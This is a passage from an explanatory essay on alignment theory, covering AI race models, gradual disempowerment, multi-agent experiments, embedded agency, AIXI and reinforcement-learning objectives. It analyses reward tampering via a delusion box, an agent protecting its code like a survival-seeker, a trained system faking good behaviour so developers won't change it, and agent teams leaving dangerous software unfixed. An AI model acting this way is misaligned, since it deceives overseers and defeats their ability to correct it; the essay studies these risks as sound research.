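A team that knows neither team's capability has an even chance of winning. Reducing its safety by 0.01 raises both its chance of winning and its risk of causing a disaster by about 0.005, so it gains nothing. A team that knows only its own capability, *x*, sets its safety at *x*/2, so weak teams take large risks. When both capabilities are public, the stronger team always wins and sets its safety equal to its lead, up to a maximum of 1. If it is 0.1 ahead, the chance of disaster is 90%.

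Disaster in this model is always least likely when teams know nothing about capabilities, even their own, but knowing every team's capabilities can be safer than knowing only one's own. With enmity and μ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 1/2 if teams know nothing, 7/9 if they know only their own capabilities and 2/3 if they know everyone's. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a later model, also finds that information can reduce risk, because states may discover that they are far apart and compete less. In the earlier model, adding teams usually raises the risk. In the example with μ = 2, going from two uninformed teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 3/5.

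Nobody in the model wants a disaster, and the AI has no goals of its own. Bostrom helped develop the model, though he also did more than almost anyone to popularize the danger of power-seeking machines. Early researchers could therefore see risks other than rogue agents, even though MIRI chose not to work on competition.

Critics worry that describing AI as a race helps to start one. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) examined the risks of the race narrative as well as those of an actual race. A 2019 article in *Foreign Affairs* argued that the perception of a race would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems, and that this, rather than falling behind, was the real danger for each country.

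Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples of companies using the story of an AI race. Opponents of a Californian bill that would have required safety tests warned that it would let China take the lead. But Transformer reports that China's main blueprint for AI doesn't mention artificial general intelligence or superintelligence and focuses on using AI throughout the economy. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Armstrong and colleagues thanked for helpful discussions in 2013, now calls the story of a race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could become self-fulfilling.

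The article is about lobbying and doesn't trace the story to any formal model. Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, which is close to what the critics want. Their model can also represent part of the criticism. With two uninformed teams and μ = 1, doubling enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 1/2, so talk that increases enmity could make a safe competition very dangerous. But the model takes enmity as given, and a reader who thinks of it as a fact about the world won't ask who is increasing it.

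### Losing influence without an opponent

The race ends when somebody wins, and everyone can recognize the disaster that may follow. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their future without a winner, a sudden disaster, or AI systems conspiring against them.

"Gradual Disempowerment" starts from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. In the United States, about 60% of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of the economy. Workers spend their wages on goods such as coffee, and that spending pays the workers who supply them. If AI does nearly all the work more cheaply, much less money will go to people, and firms will have less reason to produce what people want. A state funded by taxes on AI profits will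 also have less reason to represent its citizens.

Each step could be an ordinary business decision, since a firm that keeps humans in charge may lose to one that doesn't. People could try to resist through politics, but the firms that gain from automation would have more money to influence politics and public opinion.

A game can express some of this. Suppose each of 100 firms can save 2 by replacing its staff, but each time a firm does so, the lost wages reduce every firm's sales by 0.05. A firm then gains 1.95 by replacing its staff, whatever the others do. If all 100 do so, each saves 2 but loses 5 in sales. This is the same problem that the two robots in the corridor face, but with more players.

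The players in this game are firms, though, and the people losing influence may not be players. Suppose the firms find new customers among other automated firms. Sales recover and every player does well, but the payoffs don't reflect that people now decide very little. Kulveit and colleagues call a mild version of this relative disempowerment, in which people may still be rich but have a shrinking say in the economy. To count this loss of influence as a failure, a modeller has to add a measure of human influence, much as the gridworlds needed a hidden performance function.

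*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives but does not estimate how strong they are. Its argument depends on AI becoming a better substitute for people in almost every role. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might keep an income from capital or redistribution. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

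### Teams of well-behaved agents

By late 2026 researchers could test groups of AI agents directly. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave the same job either to one agent or to a team with a project manager and eight programmers. Every team member ran on the same Claude model and worked towards the same goals.

One job was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. They could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% brings the average to $1,445 even if everyone else is discharged. The agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers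 ran most combinations of model and team design about thirty times.

Teams of agents running Claude Mythos Preview caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than a single agent running the same model, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second job, building a news recommender without too much misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A good result on one job was therefore a poor predictor of the result on the other.

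The main problem on the sepsis job was diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to fix it when they did. Across all the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers allowed for differences in testing, noticing and fixing, the gap fell to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility explained the recommender results less well. Asking agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help on either job. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one agent in charge of the safety of the whole system.

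*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single coordinator serving everyone with a team in which each person has their own agent. Its 77 scenarios involved a shared computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, and group orders or bookings.

In the computing scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers had more jobs than their budget allowed. A coordinator running Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible value, a team whose agents could send messages achieved 30%, and a team that couldn't communicate achieved 7%. Many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Aggression wasn't the main problem. Opus 5 agents never cancelled or shrank another agent's job without consent. GPT and Qwen agents often did, but the episodes where this happened usually scored higher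 than others in the same scenario.

In the group orders and bookings, one person made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but the message often hadn't entered that agent's context before it committed. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 episodes succeeded, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without this block.

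These failures are avoidable. With clearer instructions about urgent bookings, Opus 5 teams in the clinic succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 84% for a coordinator without those instructions. But the remedies differed by setting. Having a team leader helped greatly with the computing budget, while giving one agent sole control of checkout made almost no difference to group orders.

### One player or nine?

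Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested that their two players could represent, at the extreme, "the human race and the sum total of all AI systems". This treats all AI systems as one decision-maker. In the sepsis experiment, nine copies of one model with the same goals did not behave like one agent, so shared training and shared goals aren't enough to justify the simplification.

Treating every copy as a separate player can also be wrong. The usual test for an equilibrium is whether any player would gain by changing its choice while the others keep theirs. That test doesn't apply to two copies of a program that always respond identically to the same input, because neither can change its choice alone. If such copies control the two robots in the corridor and receive the same input, either both mop, which is better for both firms, or neither does. If we count two players, we predict that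 neither robot mops, but if we count one, we predict that both do. As with the ninety ways of being switched off, the prediction depends on how the modeller counts.

Language models choose partly at random, so their copies fall somewhere between these cases. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives some evidence of what copying does. Groups of nine agents, which could complete up to eight jobs, did better if the agents made different choices. The researchers put a number in each agent's instructions, either the same one for the whole group or a different one for each agent. Groups using a model called Sol averaged 5.12 jobs with a shared number and 7.25 with different ones, and groups using Gemini averaged 5.50 and 7.25. The overall share of agents choosing each option hardly changed, so the different numbers helped mostly by stopping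 agents in the same group from choosing alike. They didn't help Haiku, which chose the same option every time.

Being alike would help the robots in the corridor but hurts these groups. So a modeller can't say in advance whether copies make a situation safer or more dangerous, and needs to know how closely their choices are linked.

### How much of this could games have expressed?

Defenders of game theory can reply that it offered tools for studying multi-agent problems, but alignment researchers seldom used them. Srinivasan and colleagues describe multi-agent systems as a long-studied field. They cite 2020 work on cooperation between AI agents and a 2025 classification of group failures by Hammond and colleagues, which covers poor coordination, conflict and collusion. They still consider multi-agent alignment "ripe for exploration". In 2016, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested extending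 their game to several humans with competing aims. Ten years later, Saklakov discussed settings with several AI systems only informally and left the theorems to future work.

The reply is right about much of the evidence. Theorists can model both a shared computing budget and firms replacing workers as general-sum games, and they can model messages that arrive late. Game theory could express most of these risks, but researchers studied them too little, perhaps partly because games with many partly informed players are hard to solve.

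Game theory is less convincing about the sepsis teams. Their members had the same goals, so a conflict of interest doesn't explain the result, and a theory of ideal players would predict that they find a good joint plan. Srinivasan and colleagues discuss a 2025 theoretical paper by Naumov and Tao, who define diffusion of responsibility as an outcome that several agents could each have prevented. Naumov and Tao also concluded that giving one agent authority over the outcome can prevent this diffusion. But their definition concerns who is to blame after a failure, and doesn't predict that an agent that would fix a dangerous program when working alone will leave it unfixed when it has eight colleagues.

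## What goes missing when the agent stands outside its world?

In a game, as in an MDP, each agent reasons outside the modeled world and affects it only through its actions. Adding more agents does not change this. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) ask what this picture leaves out. Both worked at MIRI, and their survey largely reorganizes the problems MIRI listed in 2014.

"Embedded Agency" illustrates an agent outside its world with a character named Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen, affects it only through the controller, and is clever enough to hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can change his brain. AIXI is a mathematical model of an agent like Alexei.

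Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change. She has no fixed screen or controller, and her head is far smaller than her world. She can alter herself, and she is made of the same kinds of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic and agents like Emmy embedded. Every AI system people build is embedded. Demski and Garrabrant group what nobody understands about Emmy into four overlapping problems.

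### Choosing when the choice is already a fact

In the standard models, an agent chooses by listing its possible actions, working out where each one leads, and taking the best. This treats the world as a function that takes the agent's action as input. But Emmy is part of her world, so her action is just another event in it, and if she knows herself well enough, she can work out what she will do before she acts.

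Suppose a program can take $5 or $10 and knows its own source code. If it is certain that it will take the $10, it assigns zero probability to taking the $5, and the usual formula for the expected payoff of taking the $5 divides zero by zero.

Logic can give a worse result. Say the program searches for a proof that taking the $5 yields more than taking the $10, and takes the $5 if it finds one and the $10 if it doesn't. Suppose there is a proof of the statement "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing." Given enough time, the program finds the proof and takes the $5, which makes the first half of the statement true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the program can prove this about itself. By a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955, if a system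 can prove that a proof of a statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement. The program therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

Making the agent occasionally act at random helps, but the agent can learn the wrong lesson from it. Suppose an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. The agent might benefit from a random theft, since the interviewer could not foresee it, but it would not be hired if it had a settled habit of stealing.

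Demski and Garrabrant use the banknote puzzle to show that the theory has no account of what "if I did otherwise" means for an agent that can predict itself. They do not expect future machines to be confused by banknotes, but the puzzle does point to a recognizable failure. An agent avoids a good option because of a false belief about it, and never corrects the belief because it never tries the option.

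### A world too big to model

Theorems about learning often assume realizability, meaning that the agent's initial hypotheses include the true description of the world. An agent bigger than its world can easily meet this assumption, but Emmy, who is part of her world, can't store even one complete description of it.

Suppose a cleaning robot has to predict each morning whether the hall will be muddy. It is muddy half the time, at random, but the robot considers only two hypotheses, that the chance is 25% or that it is 75%. Each muddy morning triples the odds in favour of 75%, and each clean one triples the odds in favour of 25%. After three more muddy mornings than clean ones, the robot is 96% sure of the higher figure. Eventually there have been three more clean mornings than muddy ones, and it is 96% sure of the lower figure. It switches between these two false beliefs forever, although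 it never reasons incorrectly.

The robot still has one guarantee, that its predictions will not be much worse, in total, than those of its best hypothesis. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that this doesn't ensure sensible confidence, accurate estimates or good actions. In the AXRP podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy describes infra-Bayesianism, a theory she helped develop to analyse learning without assuming realizability.

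### Trusting a more capable successor

AIXI's method of choosing never changes, so the question of whether it can trust its future self never arises. Emmy, who is part of her world, can improve herself or build a smarter machine to help her, but she can't predict exactly what either successor will do. Standard decision theory hides this difficulty by assuming that an agent knows every consequence of its beliefs. Under that assumption, an agent can trust its future self only if it already knows everything that self will do. People trust their future selves with much less knowledge, as when a driver plans the route to a new city and leaves each turn of the wheel for later.

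Formal attempts at this kind of trust run into two problems. If an agent trusts its successor because it trusts its own reasoning, it becomes inconsistent, again because of Löb's theorem. An agent can also put off a task forever if it trusts its successor without a reason, since it can always leave the task to that successor.

The successor also needs a goal, and its maker may have only a proxy to give it. One proposed safeguard is a quantilizer, which chooses at random from, say, the best 1% of a trusted range of actions instead of taking the single best. If the proxy overrates actions in that range by at most 0.01 on average, it overrates the top 1% by at most 1 on average, with the worst case occurring when all the error falls in that 1%. But a quantilizer has no special reason to build another quantilizer, so its first successor may lack the safeguard.

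### Parts that work against the whole

An MDP has one policy and one reward function, so it cannot represent a conflict between parts of an agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent with one part that forms beliefs and another that acts to get good results according to those beliefs. If the acting part becomes much more capable than the other, its easiest way to get good results may be to fool the part that forms beliefs. A similar conflict could arise if an agent that builds houses delegates the stairs to a subprogram whose only goal is to build stairs.

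Nobody has to design such a part, because a search through a huge range of possible programs may find one that pursues its own goal. This idea led to much of the later work on learned inner goals. Testing may not reveal the problem. Suppose a program is supposed to print 1 forever, a single 0 would be a catastrophe, and nobody can understand the code. As programs get longer, the longest possible wait before a first 0 grows faster than any computable function of their length. So no computable rule for how long to test can rule out every bad program.

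### The anvil and the radioactive room

The best-known example of AIXI's inability to model itself is an anvil that it might drop on its own head. *The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) presents the argument as a dialogue. AIXI's hypotheses can predict that the camera will go dark and the rewards will stop after the anvil lands. But they can't describe the anvil crushing the hardware that chooses AIXI's actions, because the formula goes on picking the best action at every later step. Bensinger adds that AIXI also has no hypothesis in which damage to its body corrupts its memories.

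A sceptical character in the dialogue proposes lowering AIXI's reward whenever it starts lifting the anvil. This might work for dangers the trainers foresee, but once the anvil has landed, it is too late for AIXI to learn. One reader objected that children would make equally fatal mistakes if their parents didn't watch them. Another imagined an AIXI spread over machines in several cities, which could learn from losing one machine that it can no longer see or act there. Someone also suggested that AIXI could learn by watching similar machines break, but others replied that to AIXI this would be just another percept.

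Bensinger agreed that the criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without an idea of death but eventually acquired one. The objections do show that AIXI might avoid many anvils, but it would do so because anvils predict low rewards, and that isn't enough when the damage is to the agent's choices.

*Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) gives an example where even experience doesn't help. A robot is cleaning up a nuclear site, and radiation in some rooms flips bits in its processor and makes it misbehave. As an illustration with made-up numbers, suppose that cleaning a room and leaving is worth 5, staying too long is worth −20, and radiation makes the robot stay too long nine times out of ten. Entering a room with radiation is then worth 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 20 = −17.5.

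AIXI calculates that it can enter, clean and leave, so it values entering at 5. Afterwards, its record shows that it stayed and lost 20. It already expected to lose 20 by staying, so it plans to leave next time and enters again. AIXI plans its future actions but never predicts them, so it can't learn that it will fail to carry out the plan. Wyeth and Hutter devised a patch in which the agent calculates what it would have chosen at each past step. If the recorded action differs, the agent attributes the difference to the environment.

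### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which of four AIXI-like agents would use a "delusion box" to alter what they perceive. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses, and the agent can program it to replace any observation with another.

For the agent that maximizes reward, the answer takes only a little algebra. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the box being real, let rewards run from 0 to 1, and let *r̄* be the average reward it would get without the box if the box is real. Using the box is worth at least *p*, and not using it is worth at most *pr̄* + (1 − *p*). So the agent uses the box at the latest when

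$$p>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work yields an average reward of 0.5, the agent abandons that work by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box works. If the average is 0.9, the agent may continue honest work until it is 91% sure.

A goal-seeking agent uses the box to show itself that its goal has been reached. An agent rewarded for correct predictions uses it to feed itself predictable observations. Only the fourth agent, which seeks knowledge, does not rely on the box, because it learns little from signals it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau concluded that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI. But they were judging whether an agent does what its design intends, and an agent that will do anything to learn more is not obviously safe for the people around it.

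Ring and Orseau then put the agent's own code in the environment, where other things can overwrite it. In a simplified case, the reward-maximizing agent gets a perfect reward from the box as long as its code stays intact, and nothing after that. It therefore maximizes reward by protecting its code, and behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is survival. It also keeps a clear view of the real world, since it only has to fake the reward. This undermines the comforting idea that a machine that fakes its own reward would be passive. They offered most of these results as "statements" with supporting "arguments" and claimed few full proofs.

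Demski and Garrabrant describe a remedy that Daniel Dewey proposed in the same year. The agent uses its present utility function to score the future it expects, instead of predicting what score it will receive. If a cleaning robot considers covering its dirt sensor, it predicts that the floor will still be dirty, which scores badly. The robot no longer gains by covering the sensor, but someone still has to supply the utility function. If the agent learns it from people, it might gain by changing them, for instance with a drug that makes them want only more of the drug.

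### Can the standard models be repaired?

Treating the agent's whole history as the state answers some objections to MDPs, but not this one. AIXI already conditions on its whole history and still can't learn to stay out of the radioactive room.

Tampering is easier to add than the criticism may suggest. The delusion box needed no new mathematics, because to the agent it is simply a feature of an unusual environment. Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, go further and make the agent's policy something the world can change. They start from an MDP with hidden states and add one equation:

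$$\pi_{t+1}=C_{s_t,a_t}(\pi_t)$$

Here *C* describes how the present state and action alter the policy π, through damage or tampering. If a modeller replaces the whole policy with the agent's reward function, the agent can change its own reward by acting on the world. The equation also separates two ways of valuing a plan, depending on whether the agent accounts for such changes. In the radioactive room, an agent that ignores them values entering at 5, while one that accounts for them values it at −17.5.

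So an MDP-style model can express reward tampering, and researchers who left it out did so by choice or habit. But the repair requires someone to specify *C*, and so to know in advance how the world can interfere with the agent. To count tampering as misalignment, Everitt and Hutter also need a second utility function for the human designer, much as the gridworlds needed a hidden score.

Orseau and Ring tried removing the boundary altogether. In 2012 Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, described a world that stores the agent's code and also runs it. Write π<sub>t</sub> for the agent's entire code and memory at step *t*. The value of the agent so far is

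$$V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

where ρ is the probability that the world turns the agent into π<sub>t</sub>, *u* is utility and γ<sub>t</sub> is the weight on that step. Unlike AIXI's formula, this one has no maximum over actions. The world just runs, and the only choice is the programmers' choice of which code to start with. The agent could be a pattern of cells in a simulated grid, trying to keep its "heart" intact as other patterns fly at it.

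The anvil is no longer a problem in this model, since the world can do anything to the agent. But we can learn very little from it about what an intelligent agent would be like. Hutter and Cole Wyeth later doubted that the model was a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions. Demski and Garrabrant objected that it still relies on a super-intelligent designer who looks at the world from outside.

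### What theorists have proved since

A less drastic change is to let AIXI predict its own actions along with everything else. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) tests this modified agent, called joint AIXI, in a trivial world where the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit back as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns this rule, although ordinary AIXI's method of prediction does.

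They also have a positive result about the distribution that joint AIXI uses, which leaves some probability for the sequence ending. If the distribution is rescaled so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1, the agent learns to predict any deterministic computable world, whatever actions are taken. It is an open question whether this extends to worlds with chance in them. The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever pick such a sequence of actions itself.

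Researchers at MIRI had found another approach in 2015, using an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about programs that can consult the oracle, and it avoids paradox by answering at random where a definite answer would contradict itself. A version of AIXI with such an oracle can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, though it still assumes unlimited computing power.

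Wyeth combined the oracle with self-prediction and argues that the resulting agent can learn to stay out of the radioactive room. The agent gives every finite history a nonzero probability, so it also avoids dividing by zero when it considers the $5. But self-doubt can also hold the agent back. If it could easily swim to a better island but isn't sure that it would choose to swim once in the water, it may never jump in. Wyeth proposed a theorem that enough self-trust makes such an agent nearly optimal, but later found a gap in the proof and now doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

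The most complete framework so far is *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), published in November by a team mostly at Google that included Hutter. Its agents have beliefs about whole universes that include themselves, so their own choices are evidence about what similar agents will do. In the example of the two robots in the corridor, each firm gets 1 if both robots mop and 0 if neither does. If only one mops, its firm loses 1 and the other firm gets 2. If a robot thinks the other will make the same choice as it does with probability *q*, mopping is worth 2*q* − 1 to its firm and not mopping is worth 2 − 2*q*. It should therefore mop if *q* is above 3/4, although neither robot mops in any Nash equilibrium of this game.

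Meulemans and colleagues also show that agents of this kind have reason to expect such similarities. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents, so agents that favour simple hypotheses consider it more likely. If the true universe is among their hypotheses, the agents settle into behaviour that is nearly the best each can do by its own beliefs.

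Those beliefs can still be badly wrong. An agent that believes doing anything unusual is a sign that it lives in a terrible universe will never do anything unusual, so it will never find out whether it is right. For any deterministic policy, some set of beliefs makes that policy the agent's best choice. A similar problem led the program to take the $5, and it remains in this much more sophisticated theory.

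### Better at naming than solving

Embedded agency has so far been more useful for naming problems than for solving them. Reflective oracles do solve one problem, how an agent can have consistent beliefs about agents like itself. But this work does not show developers how to build a safer system. Meulemans and colleagues list safe self-modification as an open problem, their ideal agents are uncomputable, and their proofs require every agent to share the same oracle.

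Demski and Garrabrant said that in most cases they were not trying to connect the problems they described to specific AI failures, and they compared their work to science rather than engineering. They worried that developers would build powerful systems while still confused about what an agent is. Wyeth adds that their goal was very ambitious, because a full theory of embedded agency would amount to a theory of how to design a superintelligence.

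Ring, Orseau and Hutter all worked within the AIXI tradition and wrote some of the most precise accounts of what AIXI leaves out, which also complicates the claim that formal models blinded the people who used them. Yet tractability has affected this research too. Most of the theorems concern agents that are part of their world but can still compute without limit. Wyeth chose that case as probably the easier one, and no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address agents with limited computing power, a category that includes every real system.

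## Do trained systems pursue the reward they were trained on?

AIXI maximizes expected reward because Hutter's formula makes it do so, and an optimal policy maximizes reward by definition. Developers don't write such a rule into a neural network. They start with a network that performs badly and repeatedly adjust its weights to increase reward. The trained network usually earns a lot of reward in training, but it could do so for many different reasons, and the reason affects how it behaves in situations that training didn't cover. Researchers who treat it as an optimal policy assume, without showing it, that it will maximize reward in those situations too.

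### The goal a network learns

*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and four co-authors including Garrabrant and Skalse, distinguished the objective that training optimizes from the one the trained system pursues. The two can differ if the system itself searches for plans that score well on some internal standard. The paper's model for this was evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, but it produced people who want food, company and sex, and who use contraception.

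A trained system can end up with the wrong goal because its designers wrote a bad reward function, or because they wrote a good one and the network learned something else. An MDP with a hidden score, like the 2017 gridworlds, can describe the first problem, but describing the second requires another function to represent what the network learned.

Hubinger and his co-authors worried most about a system that has learned a different goal, understands that it is in training, and behaves well so that its developers won't change it. Its training record would look perfect. In 2019 nobody had observed this, or cleanly demonstrated even the simpler kind of mismatch.

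In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a video game with randomly generated levels in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles and earns a reward for touching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers then moved it, the agent still jumped the obstacles and dodged the monsters skilfully, but it ran to the right-hand end and often left the coin behind.

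The reward function was correct throughout, so this was not reward hacking. In every training level, going right earned the same reward as fetching the coin, so more training on those levels could not have distinguished the two goals. When the experimenters placed the coin randomly in a small fraction of the training levels, the agents missed it much less often.

### What reward does to a network

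Turner's theorems about optimal policies had helped to make reward maximization look like the natural result of training. In 2022 Turner argued that it isn't. The argument was about policy-gradient methods, a family of algorithms that developers also use on language models. The simplest of them changes the network's weights θ like this:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, G\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

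Here *a* is the action the network took in situation *s*, *G* is the return that followed, and α is a small step size. The last part is the direction to move the weights to make *a* more likely in *s*. The update makes the network more likely to repeat *a* in *s* when *G* is positive and less likely when *G* is negative.

Reward appears in this formula only as the size of a step. The update doesn't require the network to receive *G* as an input, represent it, or prefer more of it. Turner proposed replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" to see whether the usual conclusions still seemed obvious.

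Suppose someone presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The parts of the network that were active at the time were probably the ones that spot rubbish, pick it up and aim for the bin, so the update strengthens those. Later the robot learns how the button works. It could press the button itself, but that would make it keener on pressing buttons and less keen on clearing rubbish. If the robot now steers towards clean rooms, it has a reason to leave the button alone. (This step assumes that a rational agent protects its present goals, which Gallow accepts and *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes.)

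Turner argued that training which selects for high reward need not produce systems that care about reward, just as evolution selected for descendants without producing people who care above all about having them. Selecting for reward also selects for anything that reliably goes with it. If the goal in a game is the only red object, training favours agents that seek red objects as much as it favours agents that seek reward.

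*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to track how traits spread, to language models. Under the equation's selection term, a trait becomes more common if the attempts that show it tend to earn more reward than the others, whether or not anyone meant to reward that trait.

### Theorems that need every action

Some theorems show that reinforcement learning will reach an optimal policy, and Turner, who had written a doctorate on the subject, once took them as support for the standard view. The problem is the conditions they assume. The backward calculation that solved the cleaning robot's MDP covers every action in every state. If one of those states offers an enormous reward for taking cocaine on the other side of the world, the calculation carries that value back step by step until the best policy is to buy a plane ticket.

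Algorithms that learn from experience can offer a similar guarantee only if they keep trying every action in every state. A real robot that did this would soon destroy itself. If a robot has a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing the reward button at each step, and it trains for a million steps, the chance that it ever presses the button is about 0.1%. In the other 99.9% of cases, its updates never include the return from pressing the button.

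*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives some evidence that exploration matters this much. Its experiments tested whether training could teach a model to switch its approach after its own failures. The model kept its original habit unless enough groups of attempts included a success to pass a threshold. When it did learn to switch, it did so under many different rules. The experiments covered one kind of behaviour and one family of algorithms, and didn't yet include training on a large pretrained model.

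### Values that depend on the situation

Turner and Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, developed these ideas into shard theory. It describes an agent's values as a collection of shards, each of which influences decisions in situations like those that formed it. Someone may care deeply about a friend who is crying in front of them and then not think about that friend for the next month. On this account, they never had a single utility function that applied everywhere, so their inconsistency isn't a fault in one.

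Suppose our robot has one shard that formed around rubbish and another that formed around helping the resident. A utility maximizer with both aims would trade them off at a fixed rate, and a mistake in that rate would affect everything it did. Under shard theory, which aim has more influence on the robot changes when it sees rubbish or the resident. Researchers might be able to weaken one shard and leave the other mostly intact. A mixture of good and slightly wrong values might also produce mostly good behaviour, whereas a strong maximizer could push a small error to an extreme.

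The early evidence was mainly about people. Human brains learn partly from reward signals, but most people who hear about electrodes that stimulate those signals don't want one, because they would rather do things they already care about, such as looking after their dogs. Turner granted that some people do care about reward for its own sake, and expected AI systems to have weaker values of this kind as well. A critic replied that human brains are not pure reinforcement learners, so the comparison is weak evidence about systems trained mainly with reward.

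A maze experiment tested this more directly. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent, drawn as a mouse, to find cheese that was always in a small area at the top right. In 2023 Turner and several collaborators examined one of the trained networks. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the top right. It was more likely to go to the cheese if the cheese was close to the point where the two routes split. Straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers controlled for path length.

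They also found eleven channels inside the network that tracked where the cheese was. Each channel was a grid of signals laid out roughly like the maze. By changing a single signal in one channel, they could often draw the mouse towards a square with no cheese, especially if the square was nearby.

This is good evidence that one network can learn two goals and weight them differently in different mazes. The effect of straight-line distance to the cheese fits shard theory better than a utility function that values both the cheese and the corner, because a planner's choices would depend on the number of steps to the cheese instead. The network was small and could not reflect on its own goals, so the result doesn't show whether a system that can reflect would keep its shards separate.

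### Would the shards survive?

Nate Soares of MIRI thought they would not. He and Turner disagreed over Turner's proposal to train an AI so that it acquired a shard that values diamonds. MIRI had used diamonds years earlier to illustrate how hard it is to give an ideal agent a goal in the real world. Turner's proposal gave an unusually concrete account of how the training might go.

Soares objected that if all the training is about diamonds, the robot will never learn to think very well. If the developers add tasks that require thinking, the rewards from those tasks will also build goals such as understanding the world or saving memory. Even the diamond-related goals may be slightly wrong, such as a goal about glittering things or about being close to a diamond.

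In his view, these impurities become dangerous when the system is clever enough to notice that its values conflict and tries to resolve them. Many people who could never kill a hundred thousand others one at a time could drop a bomb that kills as many. Someone who notices this might decide to care more about distant victims or less about nearby ones. The choice depends on details of how they reflect, and the more strongly felt value doesn't always prevail. Turner's account barely explained why the diamond shard would prevail.

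Soares added that the original problem was to make an agent that definitely maximizes diamond, because a solution would teach researchers how to aim an idealized mind at a target. An AI that makes some diamonds among many other things doesn't solve that problem. This is fair, but partly a disagreement about which problem to work on. Someone who wants an AI that keeps some concern for people may accept less than perfect maximization. Soares's point about reflection is harder to avoid, and neither the mouse nor the coin agent can help answer it.

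### Planners, powerful training and faulty graders

Turner's argument has less force for agents that plan. A planner predicts where different actions will lead and picks the action whose predicted outcome scores highest, so the score does guide its choices. Turner accepted that AIXI would seize its reward channel, but denied that trained systems become like AIXI as they improve. Turner suggested that the important factor is how much of a system's computation is search at the time of acting.

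Even a planner gains nothing by tampering with its reward signal if its designers define reward in terms of its own model of the world. "Optimizing reward" can therefore describe two very different agents, one that pursues the signal itself and one that pursues the outcomes its designers specified.

Another critic accepted Turner's headline claim but not his reassuring conclusion. If the computer that trains an agent is part of the world, some policies can write a large number into the memory that stores the reward. These policies score higher than any policy that does the intended task, so a powerful enough training algorithm should find them. The resulting agent wouldn't need a concept of reward, because it might just care about the number in that memory. A defender of shard theory replied that an update depends on what the current network does, so training can't reinforce a trick the network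 never tries. The critic answered that future algorithms might search much more widely than today's. He also pointed to drug addiction, in which a fairly crude reward system sometimes overrides the judgment of a person who can see what is happening.

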